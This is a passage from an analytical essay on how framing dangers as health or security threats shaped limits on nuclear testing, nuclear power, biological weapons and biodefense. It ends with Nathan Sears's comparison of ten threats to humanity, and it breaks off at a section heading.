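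Fallout levels were still far below the official limits, as the Atomic Energy Commission repeatedly said. Its critics, including the chemist Linus Pauling, replied that any dose might do some harm and that fallout reached everyone. If it caused one extra death per 100,000 people, a risk too small for most studies to detect, it would kill 30,000 in a world of three billion. Both sides could accept the same measurements but disagreed about whether to judge fallout by the risk to each person or by the total number of deaths.

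In St. Louis, the Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of scientists and residents, collected its own evidence through the Baby Tooth Survey, which began in December 1958 under the physician Louise Reiss. The committee asked parents to send in their children's milk teeth, along with where and when each child was born, and gave the children a button in return. Local universities ran the laboratory work, and the survey had gathered about 320,000 teeth when it ended in 1970.

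A milk tooth forms before birth and in the first year or so of life, so its strontium-90 content reflects what the mother and infant ate and drank in those months. Reiss published early results in *Science* in November 1961, showing that levels had risen steadily in children born during the 1950s. The survey is most famous for finding that children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much strontium-90 in their teeth as children born in 1950.

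That comparison could not have influenced the test ban. Children lose their first milk teeth at about six, so teeth from the 1963 births reached the laboratory only in the late 1960s. When governments negotiated the treaty, the survey could cover only children born up to about 1957. It also relied on volunteers around a single city and measured exposure, not illness. But it was very effective at turning a dispute about distant explosions into facts about children whom St. Louis parents knew.

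Health agencies gained some authority over radiation in these years, but not over nuclear weapons. In 1959 Eisenhower created the Federal Radiation Council to advise on exposure standards, and gave the health department the main responsibility for monitoring radiation in the environment. In the summer of 1962, fallout from tests in Nevada sent radioactive iodine into Utah's milk, and state health officials asked dairies to divert some of it. The council then declared that its standards applied to ordinary peacetime activities and had never been meant for fallout, which was the source of radiation that had frightened the public.

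### Why the test ban came in 1963

The Partial Test Ban Treaty forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed it in August 1963, and it took effect that October. In the preamble, the parties say they want to end radioactive contamination of the human environment. A later article uses the language of national security, letting any party withdraw if extraordinary events have endangered its "supreme interests".

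Public fear of fallout helped bring about a voluntary pause in testing from late 1958 but did not sustain it. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, and in October set off the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States followed with a series of tests in the Pacific. In 1962 the two countries carried out about 175 tests, more than in any other year, even though the tooth survey had published its first results and the protest movement was large. That increase is hard to reconcile with a purely health-based explanation of testing policy.

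The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought Kennedy and Khrushchev close enough to war to frighten them both, and both wanted a visible agreement. Both also worried about new nuclear powers, especially China, with which Khrushchev was quarreling openly. Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in June 1963. Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban in July, and the negotiators in Moscow finished in less than two weeks.

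But the crisis does not explain why they agreed on this particular limit. Eisenhower had offered to ban only atmospheric tests in 1959, and Kennedy had offered a similar treaty in August 1962, two months before the crisis. Khrushchev had turned down both. The idea was already under discussion because years of protest had put governments under the most pressure to stop atmospheric tests. Such a ban was also easier to negotiate, because aircraft and ground stations could detect debris from an atmospheric test at a distance, whereas an underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to settle such doubts, but the Soviet Union would allow no more than three.

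In his television address of July 26, Kennedy gave reduced tension as his first reason and freedom from fallout as his second, followed by preventing the spread of the weapons and limiting the arms race. He spoke of children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones. He was seeking Senate votes and may have chosen that image because it persuaded people, which would be evidence that the audience had accepted the health framing.

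Fear of fallout probably explains mainly the treaty's terms, while the diplomacy after the Cuban missile crisis explains mainly its timing. The French case supports the view that health concerns mattered a good deal. France refused to sign and went on testing above ground in the Pacific. Australia and New Zealand sued at the International Court of Justice in 1973 over the fallout, and in 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground, though no new missile crisis had occurred.

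### What the treaty stopped

The treaty did constrain the armed forces, but it left them an alternative. The table gives the number of tests by the three original parties. Published counts differ slightly, mainly over how to count several devices fired together.

| | Above ground or under water, through 1963 | Underground, through 1963 | Above ground or under water, from 1964 | Underground, from 1964 |
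|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| United States | 215 | 132 | 0 | 683 |
| Soviet Union | 219 | 2 | 0 | 494 |
| Britain | 21 | 2 | 0 | 22 |
| Total | 455 | 136 | 0 | 1,199 |

The three countries carried out twice as many tests after 1963 as before, but all the later ones were underground. France and China, which had not signed, conducted about 70 more above ground, ending with a Chinese test in 1980. The treaty worked as a health measure, since strontium-90 in milk peaked around the time of the signing and then fell.

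The treaty had little effect on weapons. The American stockpile rose from about 28,000 warheads in 1963 to a peak of about 31,000 in 1967, and the Soviet stockpile rose from about 4,000 to roughly 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on conditions that included a vigorous program of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories and readiness to resume atmospheric testing. To get the military to accept the treaty, the Kennedy administration promised more money for part of the build-up.

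This outcome follows from treating the danger as fallout. People who object to radioactive milk have no further complaint once the milk is clean, even if there are more bombs. Many campaigners had hoped the test ban would be a first step toward disarmament, but their movement shrank quickly after 1963.

### The public image of the reactor

Civilian nuclear power began under a third framing, as progress. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, Eisenhower presented it as the benign side of a terrible invention. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave the AEC the job of both encouraging commercial nuclear power and regulating its safety, according to the *History* written by the NRC, the agency that now licenses American reactors. A single congressional body, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, oversaw both.

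In *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the proposal for what became an influential book on American policymaking, Baumgartner and Jones (1991) used this arrangement as their main example of a *policy monopoly*, in which a small set of institutions controls a subject and is supported by a favorable public understanding of it. They published the nuclear case as an article the same year. To learn how such monopolies collapse, they followed eight issues, including pesticides, smoking and car safety, over much of the twentieth century.

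They measured the public image of an issue by coding entries in *The Readers' Guide*, an index of magazine articles, and in *The New York Times*. A title counted as positive if an industry leader would have been pleased to see it. They coded records of congressional hearings to measure which institutions were involved, and added data on regulation, interest groups and stock prices. They then plotted the trends side by side, without elaborate statistics.

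The public image of nuclear power changed together with the institutions that governed it. Cairney (2011) describes the sequence in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on the theory. Coverage in the postwar years was enthusiastic, and most politicians left the details to the Atomic Energy Commission, the industry and a few legislators. In the late 1960s some nuclear scientists began to voice doubts about safety, which environmental groups and local residents then raised in licensing hearings. By the 1970s negative articles outnumbered positive ones. More congressional committees held hearings, the hearings became more critical, and courts and state governments took up the issue. As more institutions became involved, critics had more places to be heard, and the hearings produced more negative news.

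The AEC had resisted the National Environmental Policy Act, but in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the law required the agency to take environmental damage seriously in its licensing decisions. The AEC stopped issuing licenses for well over a year while it rewrote its rules.

Public opinion seems to have shifted later. The Los Angeles Times (1994) cites a 1971 poll in which 58 percent of Americans would have accepted nuclear plants in their communities. The people who broke up the monopoly were a minority with access to courts and committees. The same newspaper reports a 13-year study that found coverage in seven major news outlets unfairly negative. Baumgartner and Jones's measure cannot show whether the coverage was unfair, because it records whether a headline was bad for the industry, not whether it was accurate.

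By 1974, supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed that one agency should not both promote and regulate it. President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11 of that year, according to *Atomic Fission*, an official history of the breakup of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The act divided the AEC into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. Congress had a second reason for the split, because the 1973 oil embargo had made it want a stronger agency for energy research.

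The division matters for the fourth question about any limit, which is whether it binds the military. The safety regulator received the civilian reactors, while the weapons laboratories and plutonium plants went to the other agency, which continued to supervise itself. For a decade, the reform that fear of nuclear hazards had produced did not cover the most dangerous sites in the system.

Environmental law was later applied to some nuclear weapons plants. In 1984 a federal court ruled that the hazardous-waste statute covered a weapons plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In June 1989 federal agents raided Rocky Flats, the Colorado factory that made the plutonium cores of American warheads, on suspicion of environmental crimes. Production stopped that year and never resumed there, and for decades the country could not make such cores in quantity. The end of the Cold War made the loss easier to accept,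 but health and environmental concerns had begun to limit a central part of the weapons program while the arms race was still under way.

### Costs, courts and the decline of reactor orders

American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and did not start again for about thirty years. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 seemed to confirm existing fears, but Koomey (2013), in *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?*, concludes that it was not the main cause, because the industry was already in serious trouble. *Nuclear Power in America after Three Mile Island* (1979), an analysis dated two weeks after the accident, had also attributed the industry's trouble to lower forecasts of electricity demand, longer construction times and rising costs. It described political opposition as local but spreading.

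Safety rules and costs are hard to separate, since stricter rules were one reason plants took longer to build. But demand for electricity would have slowed after 1973 regardless of what people thought of reactors, and utilities canceled coal plants too. Even as orders for reactors declined, utilities finished many they had already begun, and the number in operation rose from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990.

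In 1976 California barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state had justified it on economic grounds, arguing that without a place for the waste, plants might become unreliable and expensive. If California had framed reactors as a health hazard to justify the ban, it would have lost in court, because federal law reserves radiation safety for federal regulators.

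In France, by contrast, the government presented nuclear power as a matter of national independence after the oil embargo and built more than fifty reactors in about twenty years. The national-security language helped the program, and so did the country's institutions. French opponents made many of the same safety arguments as American ones, but a centralized state and a single national utility gave them few courts, committees or regional governments to appeal to.

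### Limits that came from fear of war

The treaties that governments negotiated explicitly for their own security are the strongest evidence that security framing does not simply lead countries to build nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy warned that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries. The Soviet government did not want more nuclear-armed countries either, especially West Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, most countries pledge never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections, while the five that had tested by 1967 keep theirs and promise to negotiate toward disarmament. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared, although alliances and expense also held the number down.

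The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *Nuclear Perils in a New Era* adopts the historian Lawrence Freedman's description of nonproliferation and stability between the superpowers as the "twin pillars" of the nuclear order. American strategists such as Thomas Schelling had argued since about 1960 that even enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. This reasoning led to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which restricted missile defenses. On this logic, both sides were safer if each remained vulnerable, because if one side could shield itself, the other would build more missiles to get through and might be tempted to fire early in a crisis. Generals and defense officials helped work out the limit, which applied to their own weapons.

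In *The Rise and Decline of Global Nuclear Order?*, Miller attributes the sustained effort behind such agreements to the crises and near misses of the early Cold War. In other words, officials on both sides feared the weapons as well as each other. This shared fear produced positive linkage, in Floyd's sense, between two hostile states.

The early treaties did little to reduce existing arsenals. The first agreement on offensive weapons, signed in 1972, froze the number of missile launchers but not the number of warheads, and both sides responded by putting several warheads on each missile. Deep cuts began with the 1987 treaty that abolished a whole class of land-based missiles and the 1991 strategic arms treaty. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Most of that reduction came after the Cold War ended, so the security framing had allowed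 some forty years of buildup before it led to smaller arsenals.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, and the last agreement capping American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The Partial Test Ban, which owed much to fear of fallout, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which owed almost everything to fear of war, remain in force. Neither required the superpowers to give up warheads, whereas the treaties that are no longer in force all restricted weapons that one side or the other wanted.

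## Biology framed as a weapon and as a laboratory hazard

In the nuclear case, the weapon framing came first, so the effect of framing is hard to separate from the effect of timing. Biology in the 1970s allows a closer comparison. Between 1969 and 1976, the United States gave up its biological weapons, mostly for military reasons, helped write a treaty banning them, and put safety rules on genetic engineering out of concern for health. In the same period, the Soviet Union signed the treaty and began to build the largest biological weapons program in history. Officials in both countries treated germ weapons as a matter of national security but reached opposite decisions.

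### The pause on recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut a piece of DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. They hoped that bacteria carrying this *recombinant DNA* would produce drugs such as insulin, but some feared that the work might accidentally create a new disease. In July 1974 a National Academy of Sciences committee led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to put off certain experiments, mainly those that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or DNA from animal viruses. The request had no legal force and nobody had fallen ill, yet laboratories seem to have complied.

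The committee also called for an international meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Cobb (2025) counts about 150 participants in *Money and murder*, mostly American scientists, along with company representatives, officials and 16 journalists. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that the participants agreed most of the work should resume, with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger. They described four levels of containment. The lowest required little more than lab coats and a ban on eating at the bench, while the highest required air locks, showers on leaving and special ventilation. For riskier work, researchers would also have to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

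The participants wanted to postpone a short list of experiments, including those with toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. Scientists were to follow the proposals voluntarily until national authorities wrote their own rules.

According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines in 1976 that developed from the conference. They prohibited the postponed experiments and a few others, such as deliberately releasing engineered organisms into the environment. Local committees checked compliance, and the NIH could withdraw its grants from anyone who broke the rules. It withdrew grants from Martin Cline, a University of California physician, after he tried an unapproved genetic treatment on two patients abroad in 1980. However, companies that took no federal money had no legal duty to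 comply.

Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to extend the NIH guidelines to everyone, but none passed. When Harvard planned a new containment laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier kinds of work for several months and asked a panel of residents to study the matter. In February 1977 the council made the NIH guidelines, with some additions, a local law that covered companies as well as universities.

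The NIH loosened its national rules at the start of 1979, two and a half years after issuing them. In 1980 it exempted most experiments that used the standard laboratory strain of bacteria, and by 1982 it had replaced the prohibitions with a requirement for special review.

Berg and colleagues had already written that protection should be strictest at the beginning and should change as knowledge of the risks improved. Later studies suggested that the weakened bacteria were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and nobody is known to have fallen ill from recombinant DNA in those years. On this account, the NIH acted as a precautionary regulator should.

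But many people also wanted the rules to go away. Grace's case study of the conference lists possible lawsuits and future legislation among the pressures on the scientists. Stanford and the University of California also had a financial interest, having applied before Asilomar for a patent on the basic technique, which eventually earned about $255 million. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), a summary of Cobb's article, reports that one organizer knew about the application and kept quiet for fear of wrecking the meeting. Because the evidence and financial interests both favored looser rules, the episode cannot show how long the limit would have lasted if only one of them had.

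### Why weapons were not on the agenda at Asilomar

The organizers of Asilomar ruled out any discussion of biological warfare. According to the South Seattle Emerald, they knew the subject worried many participants but expected discussing it to cause alarm and overreaction, and they argued that a treaty already dealt with it. A statement accompanying the final declaration mentioned biological warfare, but weakly and with large loopholes.

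Commentators agree that the organizers of the Asilomar conference limited it to questions of safety, but they disagree about whether that was wise. One of the four nonscientists who attended reunited many of the conference's leaders twenty-five years later. In Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015), he reports their consensus that it had succeeded only because of that limit. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*, thinks the organizers had to exclude military, industrial and medical applications because the meeting's purpose was to support the NIH's earlier decision to rely on voluntary controls.

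Both describe a trade-off in which a narrow health framing gave the scientists something they could agree on in four days but left out the most dangerous use of the technique. The 1963 test ban had similarly dealt with fallout but left the warheads in place. Containment rules protect laboratory workers and their neighbors from accidents, so a weapons designer has every reason to follow them. In a dissertation on the microbiologists who advised the Army, Vogel traces modern laboratory-safety technology to Fort Detrick in Maryland, the center of the American biological weapons program.

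Three Soviet scientists at Asilomar concealed their ties to their country's weapons program. They let the Americans go on believing that Soviet biology was far behind.

### Nixon's renunciation of 1969

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He extended the decision to toxins in February 1970, and the Army destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the program had just come to fruition after 25 years. The weapons had not failed their tests, so failure cannot explain the decision.

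The main reasons for renouncing biological weapons came from a National Security Council review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had requested. Officials doubted that the weapons would be much use in a war. The weapons act slowly, because a disease takes days to develop, and their effects depend on the weather and may spread to friendly troops. The United States could already use its nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would answer a germ attack with them.

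Critics also argued that a cheap weapon that can kill on a large scale is more useful to a small state than to a superpower, which already has better weapons. By developing one, they said, the United States was showing its weaker enemies how to threaten it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, made this argument to Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the program, but the Pentagon's civilian leaders sided with the critics.

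Public anger also influenced the decision. Protesters and foreign governments had condemned the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. Giving up germ weapons was a popular gesture that did little to weaken the armed forces. Nixon's public statement included a health argument, that such weapons could cause global epidemics and harm future generations, but the internal debate was mostly about whether the weapons were useful.

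The order left one large exception. The decision memorandum, quoted in Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), confined the program to defense but allowed research into "offensive aspects" that the government needed to understand to defend itself. According to the study behind the memorandum, even a purely defensive program would require some offensive research. Thirty years later, a serious dispute arose over where to draw the line between permitted and prohibited research.

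In the meantime the renunciation made a treaty possible. Britain had proposed in 1968 that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, a month after Asilomar. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents except in types and quantities that have a peaceful or protective purpose. Nathan Sears counts it as a case in which an appeal on behalf of all humanity succeeded, although the United States supported it largely for national reasons.

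The Convention has no inspectors. Verification would have been difficult because a vaccine plant looks much like a weapons plant. The United States also had little reason to insist on verification, because it had already decided to give up its biological weapons regardless of what other countries did.

### The Soviet program after the treaty

The Soviet government had made biological weapons for decades. In the early 1970s, around the time it signed the Convention, it decided to expand the work and use new genetic techniques. It set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise but worked on weapons under military direction. At its height, the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the main scholarly history, describes a vast network of institutes and production sites.

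Soviet officials apparently did not believe that the United States had ended its biological weapons program, so they may have been competing with a program that no longer existed. Nixon had publicly renounced the weapons, and the United States had turned part of Fort Detrick into a cancer research center, but a suspicious government could see this as cover, similar to Biopreparat's own.

Scientists had their own reasons for promoting the program. The Soviet state had been hostile to genetics for much of the century, and by 1970 the field was badly behind. According to the South Seattle Emerald, leading molecular biologists agreed to work on weapons in exchange for much more money for their laboratories. Wæver noticed something similar in Western security establishments, which adopted whatever account of danger suited their budgets. The biologists may well have believed their claim about the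 military value of genetics, but it was also the only argument likely to rescue their field.

Secrecy protected the Soviet program from the kind of pressure that had shaped American policy. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Because the victims lived and worked downwind of an identifiable source, the accident might have led to an inquiry, a lawsuit or a ban. But the authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. An international team led by Meselson could not reconstruct the accident until the 1990s, when it mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release.

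The program came to light after a senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989. New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* reports that President Boris Yeltsin later admitted the program had continued throughout the Cold War. Other governments broke the norm too. United Nations inspectors established in 1995 that Iraq had run a covert program since 1974 and had produced and stockpiled weapons between 1988 and 1991.

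The United States responded partly by paying to dismantle the old program. In an example of positive linkage, the Defense Department paid to take apart a huge anthrax factory at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan.

### Biodefense after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress came to see biological terrorism as an urgent threat because of the letters, which arrived just after the attacks of September 11, and within months it voted for much more money to defend against such attacks.

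The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007) breaks down the spending by agency. The table gives figures in millions of dollars. Fiscal year 2001 ended on September 30, days after the first anthrax letters went out.

| | 2001 | 2002 | 2008 (proposed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Health and Human Services | 324 | 2,980 | 4,182 |
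| Defense | 734 | 1,046 | 1,690 |
| All other agencies | 269 | 944 | 898 |
| Total | 1,327 | 4,970 | 6,770 |

Defense spending more than doubled, but the health department received about 70 percent of the total increase. Its share of the budget rose from about a quarter to more than 60 percent, while the Pentagon's fell from more than half to a quarter. Measures to prevent states and terrorists from acquiring the weapons received less than 2 percent of the money. Counts that start from a different year or cover different programs can show much steeper growth. A reference work from ABC-CLIO, for example, cites a government report that funding grew twentyfold between 1999 and 2004.

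The number of high-containment laboratories also grew. These laboratories, at biosafety levels 3 and 4, handle pathogens that can cause serious or fatal disease. The Scientist's *Centralize biolab oversight* reports that 1,362 level 3 laboratories were registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2008, up from 415 in 2004. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that the expansion began in the 1990s, before the letters, and accelerated after 2001. It also found that no agency had worked out how many such laboratories the country needed, because each department considered only its own mission.

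In February 2010 the Justice Department closed its investigation of the anthrax letters and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's main biodefense institute at Fort Detrick, was solely responsible. Ivins had died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 2011 that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had also relied on other evidence. If Ivins was responsible, the attack that prompted the new spending came from within the defense establishment, and most of the money paid for more research of the kind that had given him his access and skill.

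Congress also passed laws in 2001 and 2002 that required anyone who held listed pathogens to register, made researchers undergo background checks and barred certain people from the work. The rules apply to military laboratories. In 2019 the CDC, a civilian health agency, stopped the Army institute at Fort Detrick from working with the listed pathogens because of safety failures, including problems with its wastewater treatment. The CDC's power to do this came from a law that Congress had passed in the name of national security.

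### Whether the expansion raised or lowered the risk

Critics of the expansion say it made an accident or another inside attack more likely. Scientific American reported that Keith Rhodes, the GAO's chief technologist, told a congressional hearing in October 2007 that "we are at greater ..." of an epidemic because there were so many more laboratories and so little oversight of them. If nothing else changes, doubling the number of people with access to a pathogen doubles the expected number who will misuse or mishandle it. Later accidents gave the critics some support. In 2015 the Defense Department disclosed that an Army laboratory in Utah had for years mistakenly shipped live anthrax to nearly 200 laboratories, although nobody is known to have fallen ill.

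Another complaint was that biodefense crowded out research on diseases that were actually killing people. Leitenberg cites a count showing that federal grants for six bacteria that officials considered possible weapons rose from 33 in the late 1990s to 497 over roughly the next four years. Grants for other pathogens, including the one that causes tuberculosis, fell by 20 to 50 percent over a slightly different period. In 2005, more than 750 scientists signed an open letter of protest to the NIH director. The NIH answered that most of the biodefense money was new, not taken from other research, and that studying these bacteria helped scientists understand infection in general.

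Some of the research has clearly been useful. In 2022, when mpox spread through dozens of countries, health authorities used a vaccine that the United States had helped to develop in case of a smallpox attack. Defenders of the program can also argue that the country cannot make or test such vaccines without high-containment laboratories, and that Ivins worked at an institute that existed long before the expansion. Background checks and tighter records may have made each laboratory safer than it was in 2001, which would offset at least part of the added risk from having more of them.

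The expansion probably raised the risk of accidents and theft, because more people in more places handled dangerous material. It also reduced the harm from some epidemics. Nobody has good enough figures on either effect to say which is larger, partly because no agency tracked all the laboratories.

Some also worried that defensive research would alarm other countries. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomblet to learn how it worked. Leitenberg describes a meeting at which the agency's outside advisers objected. The biologist Joshua Lederberg warned that the project might violate the Convention and would look like offensive work if it became known. Another adviser said that American intelligence would treat the same project abroad as clear evidence of a weapons program. The National Security Council reviewed the project and let it go ahead over the objections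 of the State Department's legal adviser. After 2001 the Department of Homeland Security planned similar studies on a larger scale. One of its officials argued that the government could not prepare for an attack without knowing how an attacker would store and spread the material.

Leitenberg expected this work to stimulate programs elsewhere and thought it safe to assume that Russia was running a smaller version of the American one. He had no direct evidence for this inference about a secret program.

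White House attention to biosecurity has repeatedly risen and fallen sharply over nearly 30 years, according to CGSR (2026), a research center at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Deudney predicted roughly this pattern for environmental alarms, although the laboratories remain after the attention fades.

### The al-Qaeda memo

Warnings about a weapon can reach people who want it. After Kabul fell in 2001, *Wall Street Journal* reporter Alan Cullison bought two computers there. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, the seller said they had been stolen from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. The files included a message to Atef, dated April 15, 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group. Al-Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, and he wrote that "we only became aware of them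 when the enemy drew our attention" by repeatedly expressing concern about how easily people could make them.

Leitenberg links this remark to a November 1997 television appearance in which Defense Secretary William Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. Leitenberg considers the claim greatly exaggerated and argues that such predictions were both wrong and harmful, because they interested the wrong audiences in biological weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center is more cautious and calls Cohen only a possible source.

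Others have explained al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction differently. George Tenet, CIA director at the time, thought it began after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. Wesley (2005), in *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan*, traces it further back, to an attempt to buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994. He also cites a manuscript in which a purported member of the group's leadership council says its leaders originally wanted such weapons to deter the United States. These accounts may not conflict with the memo. Wesley dates the biological program to about 1999, so American warnings could have turned an existing interest in mass-casualty weapons toward germs.

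Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to give his enemies credit, so the memo is good evidence of what he believed. It is much weaker evidence that the warnings caused the program. He may have misjudged his own influences, and he might have found the same ideas anyway in the books and scientific journals he recommends in the memo. The program also achieved little. It began with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, and Leitenberg concluded that the group never obtained a usable pathogen, although a presidential commission in 2005 thought it might have gone further.

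The memo also provides little evidence about the effect of framing itself, because what caught al-Zawahiri's attention was the claim that the weapons were easy to make. He might have reacted the same way if a health official had made that claim on television, and might not have reacted at all to a general who warned about the weapons without exaggerating how easy they were to make.

### Where biology fits the two causal chains

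In 1969 the United States had the same rival as when it built the hydrogen bomb, but this time it destroyed its biological weapons, so naming a rival, the first link in the security chain, did not determine what followed. The decisive link was spending to match the rival, which only the Soviet Union did. Military value alone cannot explain the difference, since both governments had large nuclear arsenals and could have argued that germ weapons added little.

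The predictions about secrecy and the exclusion of critics hold up better. Nixon's review was classified too, but outside scientists such as Meselson could reach the people who conducted it, and protests had already made the subject a political liability. Soviet leaders heard from biologists who stood to gain from the program, and nobody outside it could challenge them. The prediction that a defense agency takes charge fits the Soviet case, but most of the American money after 2001 went to a health department. That department then oversaw a large expansion of research on dangerous pathogens, so civilian control did not prevent a build-up, though it was of defenses rather than weapons. Al-Zawahiri's message and Leitenberg's inference about Russia offer only suggestive support for the last link, the rival's response.

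The health chain can start without victims, as it did when scientists restricted recombinant DNA research before it had hurt anyone. This is encouraging for technologies whose worst effects lie in the future, though it helped that the field was small and depended on one main funder. Measurement, the next link in the chain, then weakened the limits, because each reassuring result was a reason to loosen them. The rules also left companies largely free and did nothing about weapons. At Sverdlovsk there were victims and an obvious source, but the state controlled the data and the chain never started. The strictest limit on military biology in this period came from officials who had concluded that their country was safer without biological weapons.

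## Comparisons across many threats, from ozone and climate to HIV and landmines

To learn whether framing matters in general, researchers have to compare many dangers and look for what the restrained ones have in common. The history of a single technology is not enough to isolate the effect of framing. The United States built the hydrogen bomb and later gave up germ weapons, but how officials described the two weapons was only one of many differences between them. Nathan Sears made a broader comparison, of threats to humanity as a whole.

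### Ten threats to humanity

Sears asked why states fail to muster the will and resources to remove dangers that could end civilization. He looked at ten attempts to persuade governments that humanity's survival was at stake, and counted four as at least partial successes: nuclear nonproliferation, the ban on biological weapons, the protection of the ozone layer, and the warnings of the 1980s about nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. The failures were the international control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign over a "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and artificial intelligence.

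In his dissertation abstract, included in *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, Sears argued that two accounts of the danger compete in such cases, one calling for mutual restraint to protect humanity and the other for strength to protect the nation from rivals. No world authority can act for humanity, so the outcome depends on the great powers. They can agree on extraordinary measures if the first account prevails among them, but if the second does, each puts its own power and security ahead of addressing the common danger.

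Sears studied three cases in detail: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onward. According to Lecavalier and Stiles (2023), he defended the dissertation in October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. His study of AI therefore covers only the years before most governments paid the subject much attention.

Which account prevails depends on his three conditions: the stability of the distribution of power, domestic advocates and leaders' beliefs. Stability differed greatly between his two older cases. In 1946 World War II had just destroyed the old balance of power and nobody knew what would replace it, whereas by 1972 the superpowers had settled into rough parity.

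Sears's sorting of cases into successes and failures is open to dispute. Belfield (2023), in the tribute *Nathan Sears*, asks whether the Biological Weapons Convention should count as a success when the Soviet Union cheated so extensively. He also suggests that the agreement to restrict anti-ballistic missiles was an excellent example of great-power consensus. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* is much stricter and finds that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has ever succeeded. By that standard, nonproliferation and nuclear winter would no longer count as successes. If the Biological Weapons Convention were also excluded, the ozone layer would be the only one of Sears's four successes left.

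The successes all had consensus, but they also required the great powers to give up little. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five recognized nuclear powers keep their bombs. The United States had already decided that germ weapons were of little use to it. Industry could replace the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the warnings about nuclear winter produced no treaty of their own. Great powers may agree to protect humanity mainly when they have to give up little, in which case the small sacrifice would explain both the agreement and the result.

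The ten cases are also not independent of one another. *Second Only to Nuclear War*, a 2017 article on the history of climate politics, traces how scientists at a 1988 conference in Toronto described climate change in terms already familiar from disputes over nuclear winter and the ozone hole. If advocates copy language that seems to have worked, three cases may contain only a little more information than one.

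### Whether failure is true by definition

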